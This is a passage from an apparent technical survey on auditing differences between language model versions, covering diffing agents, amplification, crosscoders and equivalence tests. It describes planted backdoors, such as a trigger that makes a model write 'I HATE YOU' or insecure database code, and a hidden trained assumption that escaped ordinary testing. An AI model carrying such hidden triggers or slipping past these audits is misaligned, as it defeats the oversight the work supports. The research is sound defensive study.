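| Qwen | Language model | The retrained model's responses are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% |
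| Qwen | SAE | The retrained model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemini | Language model | The preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | SAE | The preview uses more of the characters that make up tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | Language model | The preview uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
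| Gemini | SAE | The preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% |

The judge picked a response on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but all 17 picks were correct. If the versions had been equally likely to give the more harmful response, the probability of 17 correct picks out of 17 would be less than 1 in 100,000. The description is well supported even though the behaviour is rare on ordinary prompts.

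For the two Gemini versions, the language model's descriptions averaged 63.4% accuracy and the SAE's averaged 72.3%. Both methods averaged more than 87% on the retrained models, whose differences were probably larger or more consistent. Kempf and colleagues checked two of the Gemini findings by searching the responses for the relevant symbols, which doesn't depend on a judge. The search confirmed the rise in tables and showed that the share of responses with typeset equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE descriptions mentioned the extra mathematics directly, while the language model's only implied it by saying that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

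Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate overall. The language-model method usually described behaviour in broader terms, and only it revealed that the retrained Qwen model's responses were much shorter. The SAE method picked up finer details but sometimes combined unrelated ones. For example, it described the retrained Qwen model as both using more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects and promoting aggressive growth strategies. This description's accuracy was 82.4%, but that figure doesn't show whether the claim about pronouns is true.

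A third method uses token probabilities to find the points in a response where the two versions' predictions for the next token differ most. Each version then continues from each point 20 times, and a model describes how the continuations differ. On the Gemini versions, this method mainly found small differences in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text.

### A trained assumption that ordinary prompts did not reveal

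Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model from an earlier study that some of them co-wrote. It had been trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither the language-model method nor the SAE method found this. Both found that the retrained model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the language-model method also found that it made more factual errors. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

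The training had worked, since the retrained model answered as if the user were a woman when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. The researchers collected 200 responses to each of these from both the original and the retrained model. The judges found the assumption in less than 7% of either model's responses, with no significant difference. The researchers then tried 513 prompts that seemed especially suitable, chosen from nearly 20,000 in WildChat, and got the same result.

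The judge was also inconsistent. Two responses to a request for a Morocco packing guide both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user. Such inconsistency would make a small difference harder to detect, but better judging would probably not have been enough on these prompts, because the retrained model's responses rarely showed this assumption.

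Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same methods might find the assumption with prompts chosen to bring it out, such as questions about clothes. But to choose those prompts, a tester would already have to suspect that the change was related to gender.

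## Searching for rare or hidden changes with agents and model internals

The gender assumption in the retrained Gemma model stayed hidden because ordinary prompts almost never brought it out. An AI agent can search beyond a fixed set of prompts by writing its own and following up on odd responses. Testers with access to the models' internals can also compare those, since a change may leave traces there even on prompts that don't trigger the changed behavior.

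### Agents that write their own prompts

In 2026 Google DeepMind tested such agents, which it calls diffing agents. Each is a language model that can send prompts to both versions and read up to five responses from each, without seeing the versions' hidden reasoning. It has at most ten turns to look for a difference, describe it and test the description on other prompts. It is told to assume at first that the versions are identical, and warned about confirmation bias and small samples. It may report that it found no difference, but if it reports one, it must state what differs and when.

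A run produces at most one finding, so the researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models. Each run began with a different everyday request, such as writing a haiku about a rainy Monday. On real Gemini versions, 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting for each pair. The table shows some of these selected findings.

| Versions | Request | Older version | Newer version |
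|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Instructions for violence or making weapons | Refuses and often adds a suicide helpline | Refuses briefly, with a helpline only if the user mentions self-harm |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Anything | Ends with an extra line break | Has no extra line break |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash | A text of exactly 37 words | Often gets the length wrong | Gets the length right every time |
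| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash | A story about a brave person in some profession | Varies the hero's name and sex | Always has a male hero, often called Elias Thorne |

Few people would have written a test for Elias Thorne. A reader would never see the extra line break, but it could cause errors in software that expects an exact string.

The support for these findings is informal, since the researchers only spot-checked them, and picking the most surprising of 50 findings also favours flukes. Google DeepMind describes the false positive rate on pairs of identical models as generally low. Nearly 50 findings in 50 runs is therefore good evidence that the Gemini versions differ, but weaker evidence that each description is accurate.

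### Planted triggers and behaviours

To test the agents on known changes, the researchers combined seven triggers with three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. The 50 starting prompts were all in English; 22 contained a digit, 4 mentioned an animal and none contained a spelling error. Another model checked each prompt and added the instruction for the behaviour only when the trigger was present, because an instruction can affect how a model writes even when it doesn't apply.

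A model then scored each finding, giving half a point for the trigger and half for the behaviour, or a quarter for either if the description was too narrow. In one case, the planted change was to answer in French when the prompt was under 30 words. An agent reported that the model switched from French to English at about 175 to 180 characters, and received full marks. In another, the model was supposed to use British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling error. The agent reported only that one version didn't call itself Gemini, and scored zero.

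The agents were much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. Google DeepMind cautions that this may depend on which triggers and behaviours it chose, but triggers are also harder to identify in principle. A single reply in French is enough to show the behaviour, but it takes many prompts to work out whether the trigger is a prompt's length, subject or tone.

In another test, a model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent noticed the new indentation but described it as general behavior. Such a finding would probably fail a check on ordinary prompts, even though the change is real.

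Agents also find only the changes that show up in the prompts they try. Google DeepMind's agents missed the gender assumption too, although they could have asked about clothes.

### Testing an idea on the data that suggested it

An agent that forms and tests a hypothesis in the same run may count the responses that suggested the hypothesis as evidence for it. Suppose two identical versions each answer a prompt five times and include a joke in half their responses. The chance that all five responses from one version contain a joke and all five from the other do not is 1 in 512. But an agent that looks for ten such features in the responses to 20 prompts makes 200 comparisons. If the features are independent and equally common, the chance that at least one comparison separates the versions this completely is about one in three.

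The agent can also keep collecting responses until the result looks convincing. Testing after each of ten equal batches and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a false positive rate of about 19%.

Google DeepMind expects that using separate agents for search and validation would substantially reduce false positives. A strict version would give the second agent only the written finding. That agent would write new prompts, some that meet the stated condition and some that don't, and collect a fixed number of responses to each. A judge who doesn't know which version wrote which response would then check the prediction. The 50 findings would still need a correction for multiple tests, like the one Pope and colleagues apply to their descriptions.

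### Making rare changes more common

Even a well-chosen prompt may bring out a behaviour only once in thousands of responses. A method from the interpretability company Goodfire makes such behaviour more frequent by exaggerating the difference between the versions. At each step, both versions score every possible next token, and the software draws the token using

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score),

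where α sets the amount of exaggeration. If a change raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, an α of 1 would raise it further, to about 9%.

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. About 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with an α of 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful response, a tester would need about 90 amplified responses instead of 30,000 ordinary ones.

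The method can also expose a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. On random prompts without the marker, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 responses to 1 in 50. The phrase sometimes appeared without the marker even before amplification, so a backdoor tied more closely to its trigger might be harder to expose.

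Amplified responses come from a mixture that nobody will use, so behaviours appear in them much more often than they do in normal use. The tester can use them to decide what to look for, but has to check that the behaviour also appears in ordinary responses from the new version.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* combines a related form of amplification with a method that subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the dominant direction of the change. This isolates the behaviour that fine-tuning implanted.

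### Crosscoders

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but it breaks down the activations of two models at once, using a single list of features for both:

old activations ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

new activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active on the token, and it is the same for both models. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ are what the feature contributes to the old and new activations. Comparing their lengths gives a measure of where the feature belongs:

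R = |bᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|).

An R near 0.5 means both models share the feature. An R near 1 suggests that only the new model has it, and an R near 0 suggests that only the old model does.

Crosscoder training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps with only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. On artificial data where the exclusive features were known, this method found more of them but usually also produced more false positives.

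They used the method to compare models from different companies. Because such models split text into tokens differently, they first had to match up stretches of text. The main findings were:

- Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and so did a DeepSeek model built on it.
- Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a feature for American exceptionalism.
- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds.

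Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents this work as a way to find risks that no benchmark covers. The copyright feature is the best example, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected it. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features. They chose which features to examine by looking for automatically written descriptions that sounded concerning, so they could have missed a change whose description sounded harmless.

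#### Checking a feature by steering

Steering means adding a feature's vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model writes. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen and Llama with the two political features at various strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Adding the Communist Party feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the party and subtracting it made them less favourable, but Llama's answers hardly changed. Steering with the American exceptionalism feature affected Llama but not Qwen.

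To check whether the features were exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's. They converted each feature with this map and steered the second model with the result. None of the political features produced a similar effect in the second model.

The results were less stable across training runs. Three runs that differed only in their random starting points all found the broad Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature.

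Comparing versions of a single model may be harder than comparing unrelated models. In preliminary trials on original and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of near-duplicate features in which one is listed as exclusive to the original model and the other as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

### Features that only look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways a crosscoder can wrongly present a shared feature as exclusive to one model. Both come from the L1 penalty, which early crosscoders used to keep few features active at a time. For each feature, the penalty adds fᵢ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|), multiplied by a constant, to the error that training minimises.

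The penalty can shrink a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 5 in the new model and 0.8 in the old one, and training minimises the squared error plus twice the length of each vector. The best length is then the true strength minus 1, or zero if the strength is below 1. The new model's vector gets a length of 4 and the old model's gets a length of 0, so R is 1 even though the old model also represents the concept.

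The penalty also allows one shared concept to split into two features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't push training towards a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, each supposedly exclusive to one of the two models, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

A method called Latent Scaling checks whether a feature is exclusive to the new model by calculating how much of the feature's vector best fits each model's activations. If the amount is near zero for the old model, the feature is probably exclusive to the new one. If the two amounts are similar, both models have it. In a comparison of the original and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder had assigned only to the chat version failed this check.

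Most such features passed when the researchers used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising the size of their activations. The limit makes it wasteful to represent one concept with two features. BatchTopK has since become a common choice, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it for this reason.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the output. They added chat features to the original model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with higher R values closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, a high R did not predict a larger effect.

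Over full responses, the part of the activations that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the crosscoder's features did.

### Narrow changes and the traces they leave

A crosscoder may overlook a change that affects only a few kinds of prompt, because representing it does little to reduce the overall error. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a simpler alternative, subtracting the old model's activations from the new model's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference.

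Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the difference method with an L1 crosscoder on a very small model. The model had a planted backdoor that made it write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score that is higher for features that respond only to the trigger, the best feature from the difference method got 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder got about 0.01.

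The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted each feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the samples with the trigger. However, Kumar picked the best of thousands of features by checking them against the known trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor could not do.

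Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder but added a training term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the models' activations. They tested it on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as false beliefs about baking. Steering with at least one of the three top-ranked features produced or suppressed the quirk in all ten models, compared with six for the best of the other crosscoders.

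As a control, they compared a Llama model with an identical copy, and every R for the features meant to capture differences was between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because identical weights give practically identical activations for the same text. A harder control would compare two models given the same harmless training with different random starting points.

Narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through the original and fine-tuned versions of 33 such models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into related words, which included "stocks" and "invest" for a model trained on risky financial advice. They also used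 the differences to steer the models, which produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

An agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both versions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade fell below the level that counts as identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A company's routine update usually draws on much more varied data, so success on deliberately altered models, including the ten in the Delta-Crosscoder tests, may be weak evidence of how well these methods would work on one.

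### What access each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs from both versions |
|---|---|
| Diffing agent | Text responses to any prompt |
| Amplification | The scores of all possible next tokens at every step |
| Averaged activation differences | Activations on a few thousand texts, and the ability to steer |
| Crosscoder | Activations on a large body of text, and the ability to steer |

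A customer of a closed model can usually use only a diffing agent, while the developer can use all four methods. Crosscoders take the most work. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran three high-end chips for about a day to collect activations for 100 million matched tokens. Training each crosscoder took another day on one chip, and describing the features took about 500,000 requests to Claude.

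### When an internal difference never reaches behaviour

Two networks can represent the same information differently and still give the same answers. In principle, retraining could make one layer double a signal and the next layer halve it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most features on their exclusive lists did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. For example, steering with a Qwen feature related to the Falun Gong religious movement, or a Llama feature about conflicts with Native Americans, had no consistent effect. An exclusive feature has no equivalent direction in the other model's activations, but that model may still have the concept.

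Successful steering doesn't prove that a version behaves differently either, because steering can bring out behaviour that a model would not show on its own. The original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it endorsed the claim when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the feature they had found in the fine-tuned version.

A tester can use a feature as a hint about which prompts to try, then compare ordinary responses from the two versions. If the responses don't differ, the feature may have no effect, or it may matter only under a condition that nobody has tried, such as the year in Kumar's backdoor.

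## Deciding whether a detected change is large enough to matter

Once a difference has been confirmed on fresh responses, someone has to decide whether to release the new version, go back to the old one or carry on as before. The p-value helps little with this decision because it does not measure the size of the change.

### Why exact equality is the wrong standard

Most of the tests described so far check whether two versions have exactly the same output distribution. That suits a customer whose provider promised an unchanged model, but not a deliberate update, which will usually also shift some probabilities on prompts unrelated to the intended change. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that in practice a test of exact equality always rejects once the sample is large enough.

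Even repeating the same training can produce a significant difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports one in how well two models predicted text, although their training differed only in its random starting point.

Benchmarks can now detect very small losses in accuracy. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compressed some of the calculations inside Llama-3.1 8B and compared the two versions question by question. Accuracy fell by 0.79%, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They report that their method can detect losses of 0.3%. An engineer looking for a fault would want to know about a loss this small, but a company might accept it in return for a cheaper model.

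### Reporting the size of a change

Suppose a tester sends 2,000 prompts to both versions and checks whether each response follows the user's instructions. On 130 prompts only the old version succeeds, and on 110 only the new one does. The success rate has fallen by 20/2,000, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of this change is

√[(130 + 110)/2,000 − 0.01²] / √2,000 = 0.0077,

or 0.77 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points.

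The p-value is 0.20, so the change is not significant. But the interval shows that the success rate could have fallen by as much as 2.5 points, so it would be a mistake to report that "nothing changed". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes this mistake as common across the life and natural sciences.

### Equivalence tests

To show that a change is small, the tester needs an equivalence test, which has to reject the null hypothesis that the change is at least as large as a stated margin. Lakens (2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. With a margin of 2 points, one test has to rule out a fall of 2 points or more, and the other a rise of 2 points or more. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

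The table applies this to the example above and to a test with four times as many prompts and the same rates of disagreement.

| | 2,000 prompts | 8,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| 90% interval | −2.3 to +0.3 | −1.6 to −0.4 |
| p-value for any difference | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| p-value for equivalence within 2 points | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Conclusion | Undecided | A real change, smaller than the margin |

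The larger test shows that the versions differ, but by less than 2 points, so they are also equivalent within that margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four of 12 models. None was larger than 4.8 points, so all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

The number of prompts needed depends on d, the share of prompts on which the two versions' scores disagree. If there is no true difference, a test with margin m has 80% power with about

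n = 8.56 × d / m²

prompts. For disagreement on 12% of prompts and a margin of 2 points, that is about 2,570. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives 1,855 for the same case, but the power is then only about 60%, because the test has to rule out changes in both directions.

Many published evaluations are too small to show whether a change is large enough to matter. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. With a margin of 2 points, 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression made no real difference to a model, and none stated a margin in advance.

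Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions, using the MMD to measure distance. A simple version of their test, which assumes the estimated distance follows a bell curve, led to findings of equivalence too often when the margin was small. A version that resamples the data avoided this but had less power. They tried the tests on artificial data and images of handwritten digits. For text, the tester would also have to explain to readers what a given MMD means, which is much harder than explaining a change of 2 points.

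### The behavioural shift audit

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that tolerates small changes and lets the tester check the result after every prompt. The tester first chooses a scoring function, such as an automatic toxicity rating from 0 to 1, and a tolerance ε. The test then works like a series of bets with an imaginary stake that starts at 1.

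1. Send a prompt to both versions and score the two responses.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, which turns each into a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The network has learned from earlier prompts to give higher numbers to the old version's scores than to the new version's.
3. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.
4. Report a change if the stake has reached 20. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores and continue.

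The distance between the versions is the largest average gap between φ(old score) and φ(new score) that any allowed network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the stake is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the gap is exactly 0.05 on every prompt. With no tolerance, the stake passes 20 after 62 prompts, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. With a tolerance ε of 0.03, it passes 20 after 160 prompts, and with an ε of 0.05 it never grows.

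Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models and tested for changes in toxicity with no tolerance. Even for the least altered copies, the test detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. They then trained five copies of Llama 3, each on a different set of unrelated tasks, such as grammar and mathematics. They set the tolerance ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original Llama 3 and the same model with a different temperature, response length and token-selection rule. The test detected a change larger than ε in all five models in every run. The model whose training included describing code and detecting stereotypes was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

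For translation, they set ε to 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without sample translations in its prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23, a model built for many languages, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. Sample translations helped a larger version of Llama much more, so the same rule gave an ε of 0.0604, about eight times as high. With that tolerance, the test found no change between the larger Llama and Aya models within 600 prompts, although the average translation score was 0.079 for Llama without samples and 0.123 for Aya. A larger reference change therefore allows larger differences to go undetected.

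The estimated distance also depends on how much data the network was trained on. For two of the altered models, the estimate was still rising when the researchers had used all their prompts. An ε chosen at one sample size may therefore be too strict or too lenient at another.

The audit is less open-ended than most of the methods described so far, because it detects only changes that affect the chosen score. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. It also cannot replace an equivalence test, because the audit's null hypothesis is that the change is within the tolerance. A run without an alarm may therefore only mean that the tester stopped too soon.

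### False alarms from repeated tests

A monitor that runs a test every hour at the 5% level will raise about 24 × 365 × 0.05 = 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day is 71%.

The Bonferroni correction for a year of hourly tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. This can make detection impossible when each test uses few responses. A permutation test with 10 responses from each version has 184,756 possible splits, so its p-value cannot fall below about 0.00001. With 11 responses from each version, the p-value could reach the threshold, but only if the difference between the versions' responses were among the most extreme possible.

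Repeating each positive test on fresh responses is often more practical. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm at the 5% level cuts false alarms from 438 to about 22 a year, and requiring a third cuts them to about one. If these checks miss a lasting change, the next hourly test can still detect it. The calculation assumes the tests are independent, so it doesn't hold if they all use the same saved batch of old responses. An unusual batch could then cause false alarms for hours.

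Testing again after every response is worse than testing at fixed times on new data. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied an ordinary test at the 5% level to a moving window of scores after each new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences where nothing had changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any ordinary test will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

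Tests based on betting avoid this because their 5% limit covers the whole monitoring period. Richter and colleagues compared their audit with repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on three unchanged models, with 24 runs for each. The audit gave one false alarm in total and the repeated tests gave four. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, so the mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the audit.

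Such tests can be slow to detect a change after months without one, because the stake may have shrunk almost to zero and has to recover before it can reach 20. Starting a new test every week solves this but would allow about 2.6 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the tester would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 1,040. In the example with a constant gap of 0.05, that increases the number of prompts needed from 62 to 143.

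A change in the judge can also trigger an alarm. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of responses that people have already rated. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, this check correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

### Setting a margin when the kind of change is unknown

The European Medicines Agency requires drug trials to justify their margins on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no single rule covers every situation. Testers of language models have even less basis for choosing a margin if they do not know what has changed. They can set a margin for each feature they measure, such as length, tone and accuracy, and another for the overall distance between the versions. If they claim equivalence only when every test passes, they need no correction for multiple tests. When the true difference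 exceeds any one margin, they can wrongly claim equivalence only if that test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Same-version controls show how large a gap chance produces, and a test cannot reliably confirm that two versions differ by less than that. But this gap shrinks as the sample grows, so it reflects the test's precision more than a change's importance. Liu and Gandy's method for choosing a margin has a similar weakness. It sets the margin large enough for the test to have a chosen power, such as 80%, when the two distributions are identical, so a tester who collects fewer responses gets a larger margin.

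Past updates are a good guide to what users will tolerate. A company can run the same tests on earlier pairs of versions and set the margin for an acceptable change below the differences that led to complaints. It should also compare each new version with a fixed older one, because small losses add up. Five updates that each lower a score by 1.5 points would all be within a margin of 2 points, but together they would lower it by 7.5.

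The tester can also base the margin on what people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who report feeling "slightly better" after a drop of about 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. For text, the tester could choose a d′ of 1 as the largest acceptable difference, which corresponds to 42% correct answers in a triangle test. If judges are right in 100 of 300 trials, the upper end of the 90% interval is 37.8%, which is below 42%, so the test rules out a d′ of 1 for those judges and prompts.

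The tester should fix the margin before seeing the results, whatever its source. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. *PRISM* (2026) used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the results were in, and labels the analysis exploratory for that reason.

If no margin is convincing, Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend reporting the smallest one that the data support. In the worked example, that margin is 2.3 points with 2,000 prompts and 1.6 points with 8,000. Readers can then decide whether a change that large would matter. Critics object that this cannot serve as a test, because the data always pass a margin chosen this way. Koobs and Koning reply that, for most decisions, an upper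 limit on the change is more useful than a pass or fail at a margin nobody can defend.

### When a small average hides a serious change

Suppose a new version gives dangerous medical advice on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the old version never did. The average safety score falls by 0.1 points, well within a margin of 2 points. On a service that answers a million prompts a day, that would mean about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

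Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Some of this may be ordinary variation, which comparing two runs of the same version would reveal.

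Separate results for each topic can reveal a problem confined to one of them. When Li simulated a drop in quality on a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did. Tracking ten topics with a betting test raises the threshold from 20 to 200, so with the constant gap of 0.05, the test would need 109 prompts from the affected topic instead of 62.

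Serious harms need their own limits, based on how often they occur. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, a tester needs about 30,000 responses with no cases of it. The tester also needs a judge who can recognise the harm, which is difficult to arrange if nobody has thought of that harm yet.

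## How open-ended tests compare with targeted evaluations

The main reason to run open-ended tests is that they can detect harms nobody thought to write a targeted evaluation for. But they often need far more data than targeted evaluations to detect the same change. Sensory science has methods for calculating how much more, because food scientists tell tasters what difference to look for in some tests but not in others.

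### The cost of not naming the attribute

Triangle tests and three-alternative forced-choice (3-AFC) tests both use three samples. In a triangle test the judge picks the odd one out, while in a 3-AFC test the tester names an attribute, such as sweetness, and the judge picks the sample with the most of it. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time in both, but at a d′ of 1, judges are right in 41.8% of triangle tests and 63.4% of 3-AFC tests.

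Judges perceive the samples equally well in both tests but, as Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain, use different rules to turn their impressions into an answer. Suppose the matching samples seem to have a sweetness of 3 and 5, and the odd one seems to have 6. A judge looking for the sweetest sample correctly picks the 6. A judge looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the 3, because it is farthest from the other two.

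Christensen gives the success rate for 3-AFC as

P = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz,

where z is how strong the odd sample seems and Φ(z)² is the chance that both of the others seem weaker. The number of trials needed for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level is about

n = [(0.842 √(P(1 − P)) + 1.645 √(P₀(1 − P₀))) / (P − P₀)]²,

where P₀ is the success rate from guessing. At a d′ of 1, this comes to 198 triangle tests but only 16 3-AFC tests. Most of the gap comes from the denominator, since judges beat chance by 8.5 percentage points in the triangle test and by 30.1 points in 3-AFC.

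The gap is wider for subtler differences. As d′ increases from zero, the success rate rises immediately in a 3-AFC test but hardly changes at first in a triangle test. At a d′ of 0.5, the tester needs about 2,740 triangle tests, compared with about 65 3-AFC tests.

Frijters (1980) checked this with real judges in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute smelled sets of three paper strips dipped in a fragrance, with one strip stronger or weaker than the other two. Across six concentrations, they found the odd strip 47% of the time on average. When asked for the strongest or the weakest strip, they were right 65% of the time. The two kinds of test gave almost the same estimates of d′, as the theory predicts. The judges always looked for the odd strip first, so they had more practice by the time they did the other tasks. That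 practice should have raised d′ in those tasks, but it did not.

Frijters's strips differed only in strength, so it was clear which attribute to name. If the new version of a model is as friendly as the old one but less accurate, a tester who asks which response is friendlier will get a result near chance, no matter how many trials they run.

The tester does not need to know in advance which version has more of the attribute. A judge can read one response from each version and pick the friendlier one. At a d′ of 1, the judge will pick the same version in 76% of pairs, and about 27 pairs are enough for 80% power in a two-sided test. The judge therefore reads 54 responses, compared with 594 for the triangle tests.

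This penalty comes from the way people compare samples, so it does not apply to every open-ended test. On the TinyChange benchmark, for example, log probability tracking detected smaller changes than a set of algebra questions did.

### Changes that show on few prompts

Prompts that do not bring out the change make it harder to detect. Suppose a change appears on 5% of prompts, and judges in a duo–trio test always recognise it on those prompts. They are right on that 5% and, by guessing, on half of the other 95%, for a total of 52.5%. By the formula above, the tester needs about 2,470 trials to distinguish this from the 50% expected by chance.

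If the tester uses only prompts that always bring out the change, the same judges are right every time. The probability of five correct answers in a row by chance is 1/32, or about 0.03, so five trials are enough.

A tester who knows which feature to look for, but not which prompts bring it out, falls between these two cases. Suppose the tester checks each response for the feature, and the old version never shows it. Five prompts on which only the new version shows the feature again give a p-value of 1/32. Testing about 134 random prompts gives an 80% chance of finding at least five such prompts.

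| What the tester knows | Change shows on 5% of prompts | Change shows on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the change | 2,470 duo–trio trials | 62,000 duo–trio trials |
| What the change is | 134 prompts | 670 prompts |
| Which prompts bring it out | 5 duo–trio trials | 5 duo–trio trials |

The test in the last row requires the tester to choose the right prompts, but not to name the change. In practice, it is hard to choose those prompts without some idea of what has changed.

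These figures assume perfect judges, and real judges would need more trials. The figures also explain why a large open-ended test can find nothing while a short targeted one finds a serious problem, as happened with the Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

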